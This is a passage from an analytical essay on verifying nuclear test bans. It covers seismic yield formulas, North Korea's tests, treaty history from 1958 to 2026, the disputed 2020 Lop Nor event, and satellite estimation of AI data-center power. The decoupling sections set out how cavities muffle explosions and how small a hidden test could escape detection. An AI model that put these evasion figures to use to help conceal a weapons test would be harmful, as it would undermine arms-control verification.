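Here m is the body-wave magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. A 1-kiloton test has a magnitude of 4.45, and a 10-kiloton test has a magnitude of 5.2. Both the National Research Council and Khalturin and colleagues use this relation. Seismologists are still refining such formulas, most recently in *Magnitude-yield relation for Soviet Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* (Peacock, 2026).

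In Nevada the constant is about 4.05 instead of 4.45, because the rock beneath the site weakens P-waves more. The same magnitude therefore corresponds to a yield about 3.4 times larger in Nevada than in Kazakhstan. Water-saturated clay around the device strengthens the signal, and soft rock weakens it. A Soviet explosion of about 0.3 kilotons in a Ukrainian coal mine in 1979 looked about three times smaller than it would have in hard rock.

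The multiplier is 0.75 because testers usually bury larger devices deeper, which weakens their signals somewhat. They are unlikely to bury very small devices at correspondingly shallow depths, so the National Research Council uses a multiplier of 1 below magnitude 4.

Ignorance of how much geology affects seismic signals caused distrust in the early test-ban talks. In 1960 Soviet scientists set off 660 tons of chemical explosives underground, and their delegation reported that the signal matched that of a 5-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada. The US physicist Albert Latter refused to accept this without details. Khalturin and colleagues conclude that the report makes sense given what seismologists now know about the effect of geology.

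### North Korea's six tests

The network detected all six of the nuclear tests that North Korea declared between 2006 and 2017, according to the CTBTO. The yields below come from putting the recorded magnitudes into the two formulas:

| Test | Magnitude | Yield with the Kazakhstan formula | Yield with the Nevada formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.1 | 0.3 kt | 1.2 kt |
| May 2009 | 4.5 | 1.2 kt | 4 kt |
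| September 2016 | 5.1 | 7 kt | 25 kt |
| September 2017 | 6.1 | 160 kt | 540 kt |

The other two tests, in February 2013 and January 2016, were smaller than the one in September 2016. North Korea's old, hard rock carries seismic waves well, so the Kazakhstan formula is the better guide. Walter and colleagues think North Korea buried some devices unusually deep, so even this formula may underestimate the yields. The 2017 test also set off a second event eight and a half minutes later, apparently the collapse of the cavity the explosion had created.

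The network recorded North Korea's 2006 nuclear test at 22 seismic stations, and about two weeks later a station at Yellowknife, Canada, picked up xenon. The 2009 test produced a stronger seismic signal, which 61 stations recorded, but no station reported xenon. This made the US government less confident in public. In 2006 it had said that debris in its own air samples confirmed a nuclear explosion, but in 2009 it said only that North Korea had "probably" conducted one.

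These tests were relatively easy to identify because North Korea announced them, several stations were within 1,200 km, and the country has a natural earthquake above magnitude 4 only once every few years. A state trying to hide a test would choose a smaller device and perhaps try to muffle the explosion.

### Decoupling

The best-known way to weaken the seismic waves from a test is decoupling, setting off the device in a large underground cavity. In an ordinary underground test, the explosion melts and crushes the surrounding rock, which creates strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, most of the energy goes into raising the gas pressure, and the walls spring back without permanent damage.

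The evidence that a cavity muffles a nuclear explosion comes mainly from two US tests in a salt dome in Mississippi. In 1964 the 5.3-kiloton Salmon test left a cavity in the salt, and in 1966 scientists set off the 0.38-kiloton Sterling device inside it. Sterling's seismic waves were about 72 times weaker than those of an ordinary test of the same size, according to the National Research Council. Discussions of evasion have used a factor of about 70 ever since.

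Magnitude is logarithmic, so dividing the size of the waves by 70 lowers it by log10 70, or 1.85 units. A 1-kiloton test in hard rock then drops from magnitude 4.45 to 2.6, the same as an ordinary test of about 3.5 tons. Some calculations give 3.1 because they divide the yield by 70, which multiplies the reduction by 0.75. This understates the effect, since the factor of 70 applies to the size of the waves. A fully decoupled test would reach magnitude 3.1 at about 5 kilotons.

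Nobody has shown that a factor of 70 is achievable at such yields. In 1976 the Soviet Union set off a nuclear explosion of 8 to 10 kilotons at Azgir, in Kazakhstan, in a cavity left by a 64-kiloton explosion. The cavity was too small for full decoupling, and the seismic waves were only 12 to 15 times weaker than normal. Stations as far away as Canada recorded the test at magnitude 4.06. Later computer models, adjusted to match Sterling, give a factor of 50 to 65 for the Azgir test, well above the observed factor.

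The main obstacle is the size of the cavity, because its volume has to grow in proportion to the yield. Excavating one in secret would be a major engineering project, and hard rock is more difficult to excavate than salt. Hard rock also contains cracks through which xenon can leak, and the National Research Council suggests assuming a decoupling factor of no more than 40 in hard rock. Decoupling also works less well at the high frequencies that regional stations record. Experts generally agree that the technique is impractical above 10 kilotons. The Council's seismologists also consider factors of 50 to 100 not credible for tests between 1 and 10 kilotons by the countries that most concern the United States. That conclusion is plausible, but only one nearly fully decoupled nuclear test is on record, and it was small.

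### How small a test can escape detection

The National Research Council calculated what the primary seismic stations operating in 2007 could detect without help from other instruments:

| Region | Chance of detection | Magnitude | Yield where waves travel well | Yield where waves travel poorly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole world | 90% | 3.8 | 220 tons | 560 tons |
| Asia, Europe and North Africa | 90% | 3.4 | 90 tons | 220 tons |
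| Asia, Europe and North Africa | 10% | 3.0 | 35 tons | 90 tons |

These yields are for ordinary tests in hard rock. The last row is the most relevant to a state worried about being caught, which would have to limit its device's yield to less than half of what the network would probably detect. States have usually needed several tests to develop a new weapon, and each test adds to the risk of detection. If each test has a 90% chance of going undetected, the chance that three tests all go undetected is only 73%.

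A fully decoupled 1-kiloton test, at magnitude 2.6, would probably escape these primary stations. But according to a National Academies summary, once regional monitoring is included, an evader in most of the northern hemisphere would have to keep even a fully decoupled test below 1 kiloton to hold the chance of detection to 10% or less. The evader would also have to rely on a decoupling factor that it could hardly check without testing.

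In 2026 the CTBTO gave a more cautious estimate, saying that its network can identify events consistent with nuclear tests of about 500 tons or more. The CTBTO gave a single round figure for identification, while the Council calculated detection region by region, so the difference does not mean that the network has become less sensitive.

No network can detect every violation of a complete ban. Some experiments with nuclear material release less energy than a ton of TNT, and the National Research Council considers them essentially impossible to detect from a distance. But it could not find any significant advantage a state would gain from them, so missing some would do limited harm.

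Whether a test took place can be disputed when its signal is near the detection limit. In February 2026, US officials alleged that China had conducted a secret test at its Lop Nor site on June 22, 2020. They put its magnitude at about 2.75 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*) and said that China had used decoupling to hide it (Al Arabiya, *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). China denied the accusation.

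The CTBTO first said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on June 22, 2020 (JIIA, *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, 2026). It later added that the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, too weak for their cause to be identified with confidence. Ben Dando, a seismologist outside the organization, told NPR that the evidence could neither confirm nor rule out a test (Connecticut Public, 2026). Kitov searched the recordings again by comparing their waveforms with those of other events, and left open whether a test had taken place (*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, 2026).

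The formula for small tests gives a yield of about 20 tons for an ordinary test of magnitude 2.75. Lop Nor has no thick salt deposits, so a decoupled test would have had to use a cavity in hard rock. If the cavity weakened the signal by a factor of 40, a test of 800 tons could have produced the same magnitude. The seismic record is therefore compatible with a fairly large nuclear device, a tiny one or none.

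### What an on-site inspection would add

Once the treaty is in force, a member state could ask for an on-site inspection to find out whether a suspicious event was a nuclear explosion. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve it. Inspectors could then search up to 1,000 square kilometers for 60 days, with a possible extension of 70 days. They could fly over the area, record aftershocks, look for disturbed ground or buried equipment, and sample gas from the soil. With further approval, they could drill for radioactive material.

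Inspectors need to work quickly because the evidence decays. Xenon-133 loses half its radioactivity every five days, so after 60 days only about one part in 4,000 remains. Inspectors would therefore also look for argon-37, which forms when neutrons from the explosion hit calcium in the surrounding rock. It has a half-life of 35 days, so about 30% remains after 60 days. The National Research Council expects that argon-37 alone would probably reveal a 1-kiloton test within about 150 days.

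To protect its secrets, the host could close up to 50 square kilometers to inspectors. The Council thinks this would not necessarily defeat the inspection, because inspectors could still work within about a kilometer of the explosion, and the choice of closed areas might even show them where to look. It concludes that an inspection would very likely find evidence of a test above about 100 tons if the host did not obstruct it and seismologists had located the event precisely enough.

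The second condition might have been a problem at Lop Nor, because the CTBTO's estimated locations for the two events are about 60 km apart and a circle of 1,000 square kilometers is only 36 km across. The Council also doubts that Washington would learn much from an inspection, since a government with enough evidence to request one would probably have already reached its own conclusion. States without such intelligence would benefit more, as would an innocent government that wanted to clear its name.

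## What states agreed to ban as detection improved

Between 1958 and 1996, the nuclear powers went from unrestricted testing to a treaty banning every nuclear explosion. At each stage they argued about the smallest test that monitoring could detect, but the limits they agreed on did not always match that size.

| Year | What monitors could do underground, by the estimates of the time | What states agreed |
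|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Identify most explosions above 5 kilotons, given about 170 new stations | A pause in testing, which lasted until 1961 |
| 1960 | Identify most explosions above about 20 kilotons | No treaty, though both sides accepted a threshold in principle |
| 1963 | Detect most explosions above 1 to 20 kilotons, depending on the rock | A ban on tests in the air, in space and under water |
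| 1974 | Detect explosions far below 150 kilotons and measure yields to within a factor of two | A US-Soviet limit of 150 kilotons on underground tests |
| 1996 | Detect explosions of roughly 0.1 kilotons across much of Eurasia and North America | A ban on all nuclear explosions, not yet in force |

### The Geneva experts' network

Fallout made the test-ban talks urgent. In 1954 debris from a US hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. Both superpowers were soon willing to discuss a ban, but, as *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) explains, Moscow wanted to stop testing and set up controls later, while Washington wanted the controls first. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes a deeper disagreement, in which the Americans considered promises without controls empty and the Soviets regarded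 inspections without disarmament as espionage.

Early in 1958 the US National Security Council's Ad Hoc Working Group, under the physicist Hans Bethe, studied whether outsiders could monitor a nuclear test ban. It wanted about 70 stations in the Soviet Union and China, plus mobile teams with immediate access to suspicious sites. According to the records of the State Department's Office of the Historian, the group concluded that with such a system, the Soviet Union could not significantly improve its weapons through secret tests without a great risk of detection, except at small yields.

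That July, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva for the Conference of Experts. They readily agreed that monitors could detect tests in the air and the ocean. For underground tests, they had data from only one fully contained explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada in 1957. They also had only one accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake, which relied on the direction the ground first moved at distant stations. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every station, while in an earthquake it should first move down at some. This method later proved very unreliable because background noise often hides the first movement.

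The size of the network depended on the smallest explosion it had to identify. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. US physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events of 1 kiloton or more would take about 650 stations, which the Soviet side would not accept. William Penney, head of the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 land posts and ten ships, which he expected to identify 90% of events of 5 kilotons or more. The conference recommended a network based on his plan, with 170 to 180 posts according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*.

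Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining 10%. Estimates of how many such events would occur each year ranged from the Soviet figure of 20 to the American figure of 100. The experts did not settle who would order a visit. Western delegates wanted every unexplained event to lead to an inspection, while Soviet delegates wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member. President Dwight Eisenhower nevertheless proposed that treaty negotiations begin on October 31, 1958, along with a one-year pause in US testing.

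### New data and the "big hole"

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all tested heavily in the weeks before the talks. Data from the US series, Hardtack II, undermined the experts' plan. In January 1959 American negotiators told their Soviet counterparts that, according to these data, Penney's network would reliably identify only explosions above about 20 kilotons, not 5.

Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true number was about zero. Richards and Zavales trace the error to three estimates that all made monitoring look harder than it was. Romney assumed 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or above, while the modern figure is about 7,500. He also underestimated both the sensitivity of the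 proposed network, by about one unit of magnitude, and the magnitude that an explosion of a given yield would produce.

Only two of the eight underground explosions in Hardtack II had produced signals good enough for judging the network, but they were still an improvement on Rainier alone, as the US delegate James Fisk told officials in Washington. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records his remark. It also records an argument that if the talks had to fail, the United States would look much better if they failed over controls than over the link to wider disarmament. Officials were considering the data and the political value of a dispute over controls in the same meeting, though the memorandum doesn't suggest that anyone distorted the data.

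The theory of decoupling appeared at almost the same time. Albert Latter calculated that a large cavity could weaken a test's seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, though a later nuclear test achieved only about 70. Soviet negotiators asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money on ways around it. Bethe, who helped present the theory to them, recalled that they "seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole". They eventually accepted the physics but denied that anyone could make it work in practice. In 1962, American engineers planned a cavity for a test of just 100 tons. They expected it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to build it, even though they did not have to keep the project secret.

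### A ban above magnitude 4.75

Eisenhower responded in April 1959 by proposing a treaty that would ban only the tests monitors could detect. It would have covered these "policeable" tests in the ocean and in the atmosphere up to 50 km. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused because the United States could have kept testing underground and in space.

In February 1960 the United States offered to extend its proposed test ban to underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75. Inspectors would visit the sites of about 30% of unidentified seismic events, or roughly 20 a year in the Soviet Union. In March the Soviet Union accepted the threshold but not an inspection quota, on the condition that both sides also refrained from smaller tests. Both governments had now accepted, at least in principle, a treaty threshold based on what seismologists thought they could identify.

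The line would have been in a strange place. The formula that US seismologists apparently used was:

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log10 Y

An early estimate equated a seismic magnitude of 4.75 with a yield of about 19 kilotons. Later measurements showed that this magnitude corresponds to about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 kilotons at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. A treaty limiting tests to that magnitude would therefore have allowed American tests four times as large as Soviet ones, although neither side knew it.

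In August 1961 the United States offered to drop the threshold and ban all tests in return for more control posts or inspections. Three days later the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and began its largest test series yet. It had obviously been preparing for some time. A panel under Bethe concluded that during the pause Soviet scientists had done much of the preliminary research, which seismic stations cannot detect.

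### Three inspections or seven

New research both helped and complicated the next two years of talks. Better records cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, of which only 10 to 15 would remain unidentified. Seismometers in deep boreholes proved five to ten times as sensitive as those on the surface.

But in December 1961 the United States had carried out the 3-kiloton Gnome test in a New Mexico salt formation, and seismologists badly misjudged its location. They estimated its depth at about 130 km, when it was about 350 meters, so they would have classified it as an earthquake. The explosion site also lay outside the area inspectors could have searched under Moscow's proposed rules.

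In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed two draft treaties. One would have banned all tests and required inspections, and the other exempted underground tests and required no inspections. The Soviet Union rejected both. The Cuban missile crisis that October made President John F. Kennedy and Khrushchev more flexible. Kennedy asked for eight to ten inspections a year, and Khrushchev offered two or three. By early 1963, according to Daley, the United States was asking for seven and the Soviet Union was offering three. Washington also wanted at least seven automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil, and Moscow would accept three.

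The difference between three inspections and seven mattered. Suppose that 12 Soviet earthquakes a year remained unidentified, that Moscow hid one test among them, and that inspectors chose at random from the 13 events. Three inspections would have a 23% chance of including the test, and seven would have a 54% chance. If Moscow hid three tests, the chances of including at least one would be 52% and 88%. Intelligence could have improved the choice of sites, but inspectors would still have had to find the right spot. Seismologists could estimate these odds but could not say which were good enough, because that depended on what a secret test was worth and what would happen to a state caught conducting one.

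Kennedy also had to persuade the Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds majority. In March 1963 Romney testified that the system under consideration would detect most tests down to 1 kiloton in granite but only down to 20 kilotons in loose sediment, and that decoupling could weaken signals by a factor of 200. Richards and Zavales think a comprehensive treaty would probably have failed in the Senate even if Moscow had agreed to an acceptable number of inspections.

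### What the 1963 treaty left out

On July 2, 1963, Khrushchev accepted a treaty that would not cover underground tests. Negotiations opened in Moscow on July 15 with a last American attempt at a complete ban. The only seismologist in the US delegation, Frank Press, asked to meet Soviet colleagues but was told that they were all away or unavailable. By July 25, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had agreed on the text of the Limited Test Ban Treaty. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, as well as any others that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders. It contains no verification measures, because the parties assumed that their national technical means would be enough.

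The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is the best example of a treaty whose scope followed what states could detect, though not exactly. It bans tests in outer space and inland waters, although a 1962 panel under Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, had found that both would be difficult to detect. Leaving out underground tests also suited people who cared little about verification. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported ratification only on condition that an extensive underground program continued. Kennedy agreed, and the Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19.

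The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

### A limit of 150 kilotons

By the early 1970s seismologists could detect and identify underground tests far smaller than those restricted by the next treaty, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed it in July 1974, after failing to agree on limits for their missiles. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how the treaty's limit on explosive yield was chosen. The US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100. Before the Soviet side could reply, the Secretary of Defense, James Schlesinger, insisted on at least 150.

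Stations outside the Soviet Union could easily have monitored any of the three limits. Van der Vink and Paine think Washington probably chose 150 kilotons because it would interfere least with the US weapons program. The limit also removed a Soviet advantage, since large explosions in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas while the Soviet Union had a remote Arctic site. It did not take effect until 1976, which gave both countries almost two years to test larger warheads.

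Measuring the yield of these tests was harder than detecting them, which was easy. US estimates of Soviet yields had an uncertainty of a factor of two, so about 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Nixon and Ford administrations thought this adequate because repeated tests above the limit would be detected, and they did not expect an occasional violation to bring much military benefit.

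From 1976, US Air Force estimates put many Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. These estimates were too high because the Air Force's formula came from tests in Nevada and the Sahara, where the rock weakens seismic waves more than at the Soviet sites. In 1965, the formula had already given 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton US test in Alaska.

The formulas for Nevada and Kazakhstan in the previous section differ by 0.4 units of magnitude, so a legal 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan would look like about 510 kilotons on the Nevada formula. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific advisers accepted the need for a correction, but recommended only about half the correction the data supported, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. With half the correction, the same test would still look like about 280 kilotons.

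The US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations throughout the 1980s, although several technical reviews found no basis for the charge. According to van der Vink and Paine, the best available correction left only a few tests above 150 kilotons, all within normal measurement error.

Pentagon officials also told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. That was possible but unlikely, because a 300-kiloton test has only about a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less. If the errors were independent, the chance that two such tests would both look legal would be about 1 in 1,600. But repeated tests do not reduce a systematic error such as the geological one. To remove that error, the Americans needed to record explosions of known yield at the Soviet site. The treaty provided for an exchange of such data only after ratification, and the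 Senate had not ratified it.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismic estimates of yield with CORRTEX, a method that requires access to the test site. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about 10 meters from the nuclear device. The shock wave crushes the cable, and they calculate the yield from how fast it shortens. The administration expected an accuracy of a factor of 1.3. CORRTEX cannot detect a secret test because it requires a drilled hole and the tester's help.

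Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismology. One reason is that seismologists can combine measurements of different kinds of waves. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is K^(1/√Z). Two methods with a factor of 2 give about 1.6, and three give about 1.5.

In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, each country measured a nuclear test at the other's site. According to press reports, CORRTEX measured the Nevada test at 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have been a US violation. Soviet seismic measurements gave 140, the yield the Americans had planned. The test showed that a measurement slightly above a limit is poor evidence of cheating. It didn't show which method is generally better, since it was a single test and the CORRTEX result was within its stated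 margin of error.

The experiment and the data exchanged alongside it helped settle the dispute. The two governments agreed on new verification rules with on-site measurements, and in September 1990 the Senate approved the treaty unanimously. The two countries had carried out about 500 tests since it took effect. That year the US government softened its accusation, reporting only that "past evidence suggested" some violations.

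### From the Group of Scientific Experts to a complete ban

While governments argued over large tests, the multilateral disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts in 1976. The group worked out how states could share seismic data and tested its ideas in joint trials. Daley notes that it worked for two decades on concepts that later became part of the comprehensive treaty's verification system. It could do this without waiting for governments to agree on a ban.

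A trial network planned for 1995 shows how much seismology had improved. The 1958 plan had called for about 170 posts, each with around ten stations. The new design had about 20 such arrays and 30 single stations, yet its designers expected it to locate events down to magnitude 3 to 3.5 in much of Eurasia and North America. Those magnitudes correspond to yields of about 35 to 110 tons for ordinary explosions in hard rock.

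The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has no yield threshold, went further than any of these instruments could. The five recognized nuclear powers agreed during the negotiations that it prohibits any explosion with a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small. A total ban avoids the arguments over yield that troubled the 1974 treaty, but creates new ones about experiments that release almost no energy. The treaty also settled the dispute about inspections that the experts had left open in 1958. The Executive Council votes on each inspection request, so a suspicious event does not trigger an inspection automatically and no state has a veto.

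### Rejection, withdrawal and new accusations

On October 13, 1999, the US Senate voted 51 to 48 against the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which needed 67 votes to pass. Opponents doubted that monitors could catch very small tests. Many also wanted to keep the option of testing to make sure that aging US weapons still worked, an objection that better seismology could not answer. Spring's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999), a paper written for the conservative Heritage Foundation days before the vote, opened by warning that the treaty would permanently prevent the United States from testing.

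Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it was matching the US position. Russia remains a signatory. By September 2026, 179 states had ratified the treaty, but it was still not in force, and Moscow blamed Washington for this, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026).

The voluntary halt to testing has since come under pressure. In October 2025 President Trump said that the United States would resume nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Russia made a similar threat, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026). In February 2026 Washington accused China of conducting a secret test in June 2020, discussed in the previous section. Christopher Yeaw, the US official responsible for arms control, saw "very little possibility" that it was anything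 but an explosion, according to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. The Arms Control Association reported that the Norwegian seismological foundation NORSAR found wave patterns that fit an explosion, but warned that an earthquake can produce the same pattern when only one good station records it. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive either way.

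The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) gives the alleged yield as 10 tons, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that China muffled the explosion. A 10-ton test in hard rock would produce a magnitude of about 2.45 even without a cavity to muffle it, and the recorded magnitude was about 2.75. The 10-ton figure makes more sense as the explosion's apparent yield, before any allowance for decoupling.

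Washington also accuses Russia of secret low-yield tests. Russia says its experiments never reach a self-sustaining chain reaction. If so, they are legal. Nukewatch's *Will the Trump administration's accusations doom the nuclear test ban treaty?* points out that outsiders can hardly tell legal experiments from banned ones without being at the site.

The United States and the CTBTO draw opposite conclusions from this gap in detection. In October 2026 the US mission to the United Nations called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". The CTBTO argues for bringing the treaty into force so that states can use its provisions for investigating small explosions. In November it rehearsed an inspection in Namibia, where about 250 experts from more than 60 countries searched for planted evidence of an imaginary test, as its head explained in Kommersant's *Меня тревожит,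 когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

Some states have tried to narrow the gap. In May the United States, Britain and France proposed talks among the five recognized nuclear powers on improving the detection of tests "of any yield". In September the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to detect decoupled tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). CNN reported that the United States and China had discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites, but Chinese officials denied having proposed any.

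### Did detection or politics draw the lines?

Detection capability alone did not determine what states agreed to ban. The limits in the 1960 proposal roughly matched what instruments could detect, and those in the 1963 treaty came close. But the 1974 limit was far higher than monitoring required, and the 1996 ban covers explosions that no distant station can detect.

Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a test ban used technical doubt as a pretext. Both worked for organizations that had set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union, so they had a stake in the dispute. But they quote Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official who opposed a complete ban. He wrote in 1988 that some in the government saw CORRTEX's limitations "as virtues" because time spent on it would delay a complete ban. The pretext explanation fits the 1980s well, but it fits 1958 to 1963 less well because Eisenhower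 and Kennedy apparently wanted a complete ban and some of the doubts were real. Bethe presented the theory of decoupling even though he supported a ban, and seismologists mislocated the Gnome test.

Detection research and test-ban politics shaped each other. The failure to agree on a broader ban was largely responsible for the research that would have made one easier to verify. Before 1960 the US government spent about $0.7 million a year on pure seismology. After the setbacks at Geneva, a US panel recommended about $18 million a year, and Congress provided it. The money paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations. Seismologists used it to learn to identify explosions by their weak surface waves, and by the late 1960s they could monitor a ban at the level Washington had wanted in 1963. They got much of their practice from the underground tests that the 1963 treaty permitted.

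Gallagher's 1999 book *The Politics of Verification* (which shares its title with van der Vink and Paine's article) follows the test-ban debates from Eisenhower to Clinton. It is the source of Daley's point that "adequate" verification is a political settlement. Instruments only narrow the range of reasonable opinions about a treaty. A settlement requires a coalition within each state as well as a bargain between states, and opponents can prevent it by treating every conceivable way of cheating as a reason to refuse.

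The record of 1963 largely supports this. In 1960 Washington had considered it enough to inspect 30% of unidentified events. That rule would have required only three to five inspections for the 10 to 15 unidentified events a year that it expected by 1962, close to what Khrushchev was offering. Washington could fairly reply that it now wanted to ban smaller tests too, and that many more small earthquakes would remain unidentified. But the choice of seven inspections was still a judgment about risk and about what the Senate would accept. There was no such bargaining over atmospheric tests, because they were so easy to detect that there was little to settle.

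The 1999 vote is more ambiguous. Seismologists could by then detect explosions many times smaller than in 1963, and the treaty provided for inspections that Moscow had once refused, yet a majority of the Senate voted against it. Better detection was not enough to win approval, but many senators objected to giving up testing at all, so the vote is weaker evidence about how they judged verification. In 1990 the Senate had unanimously approved a treaty that allowed testing to continue.

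Gallagher's argument is hard to refute because almost any outcome can be described as a political settlement. The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit is a fairer test because the officially stated uncertainty stayed at a factor of two from one administration to the next. Nixon and Ford considered that adequate. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, the Reagan administration replaced "adequate" verification with a stricter standard of "effective" verification, which emphasized on-site inspection, and decided that the 1974 treaty did not meet it.

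## Seeing data centers from outside: imagery, heat and electricity

No international network detects data centers the way the CTBTO's stations detect nuclear explosions. The closest public equivalent is a database of 99 AI data centers that the research group Epoch AI builds from satellite pictures and public records. Intelligence agencies have sharper satellite pictures and more analysts but publish little, so the database is the best available guide to what a competent government could do. It relies mostly on visible features. Heat and electricity use are more closely tied to computing but harder to measure from another country.

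### From fans to megawatts

Almost all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, which the operator has to remove before the chips overheat. At air-cooled sites, the exhaust air is only 14 to 25°F (8 to 14°C) warmer than its surroundings, according to ASU News' *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026). If the air warms by 11°C, removing 40 MW of heat takes about 3,000 cubic meters of air a second. Moving that much air requires many large fans, usually on the roof or beside the building.

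Optical satellites, which record reflected sunlight, can photograph those fans. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, with pixels 10 meters wide, can show cleared land and new roofs. Counting the fans requires pixels about 30 centimeters wide, and commercial images that sharp can cost several thousand dollars each.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group turns such pictures into an estimate. The group first has to find the site, usually with the help of company announcements, news reports or other databases. For example, after a newspaper reported that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, analysts searched images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings there by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana.

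Analysts then look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data center from most other large buildings. A building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

The next step is to convert the cooling equipment into power. From the specifications of hundreds of products, Epoch AI worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size and its number of fans. The formula is:

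IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to the computing hardware alone. The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. To estimate the whole facility's power, the group multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for most others.

At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. A model based on these figures gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit for the towers converts to about 212 MW.

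Permits are a useful check wherever authorities publish them. US data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists their number and size. To estimate the number of chips, analysts divide IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server's power. If they do not know which chips are inside, they infer the type from the owner's purchases and the date the site opened.

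### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site estimated at 100 MW therefore probably has between 71 and 140 MW. Errors of up to a factor of two are possible, because the same cooling unit can remove more or less heat depending on how the operator runs it. Where analysts had another figure to compare with, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This range makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, since the group had adjusted the model to fit the same data.

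Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. Analysts at first mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, so the model gave an unrealistic 1,500 MW for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, although it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

The largest site in the database is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Its estimated IT power was 946 MW in September 2026. By early November, an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had overtaken it with 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Epoch AI's latest ranking has Colossus 2 ahead again, at 1,246 MW.

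*Colossus 2* bases its 946 MW figure on a company filing as well as satellite pictures. The filing describes three groups of servers with a combined power of at least 830 MW. Multiplying this by 1.14, Epoch AI's usual allowance for other computing equipment, gives 946 MW. Separate estimates came to about 850 MW from the cooling equipment and 900 MW from the gas turbines, so the pictures agreed with the company's account to within about 10%.

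In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1,000 MW, but satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

The method also works in China, at least for estimating power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia from land clearing in October 2023 to 170 MW of IT power in August 2026. Analysts judged whether a building was in use by looking for water vapor above the cooling towers, parked cars and colored fringes around the fans. The fringes appear when the fan blades are moving, because the satellite records different colors at slightly different moments.

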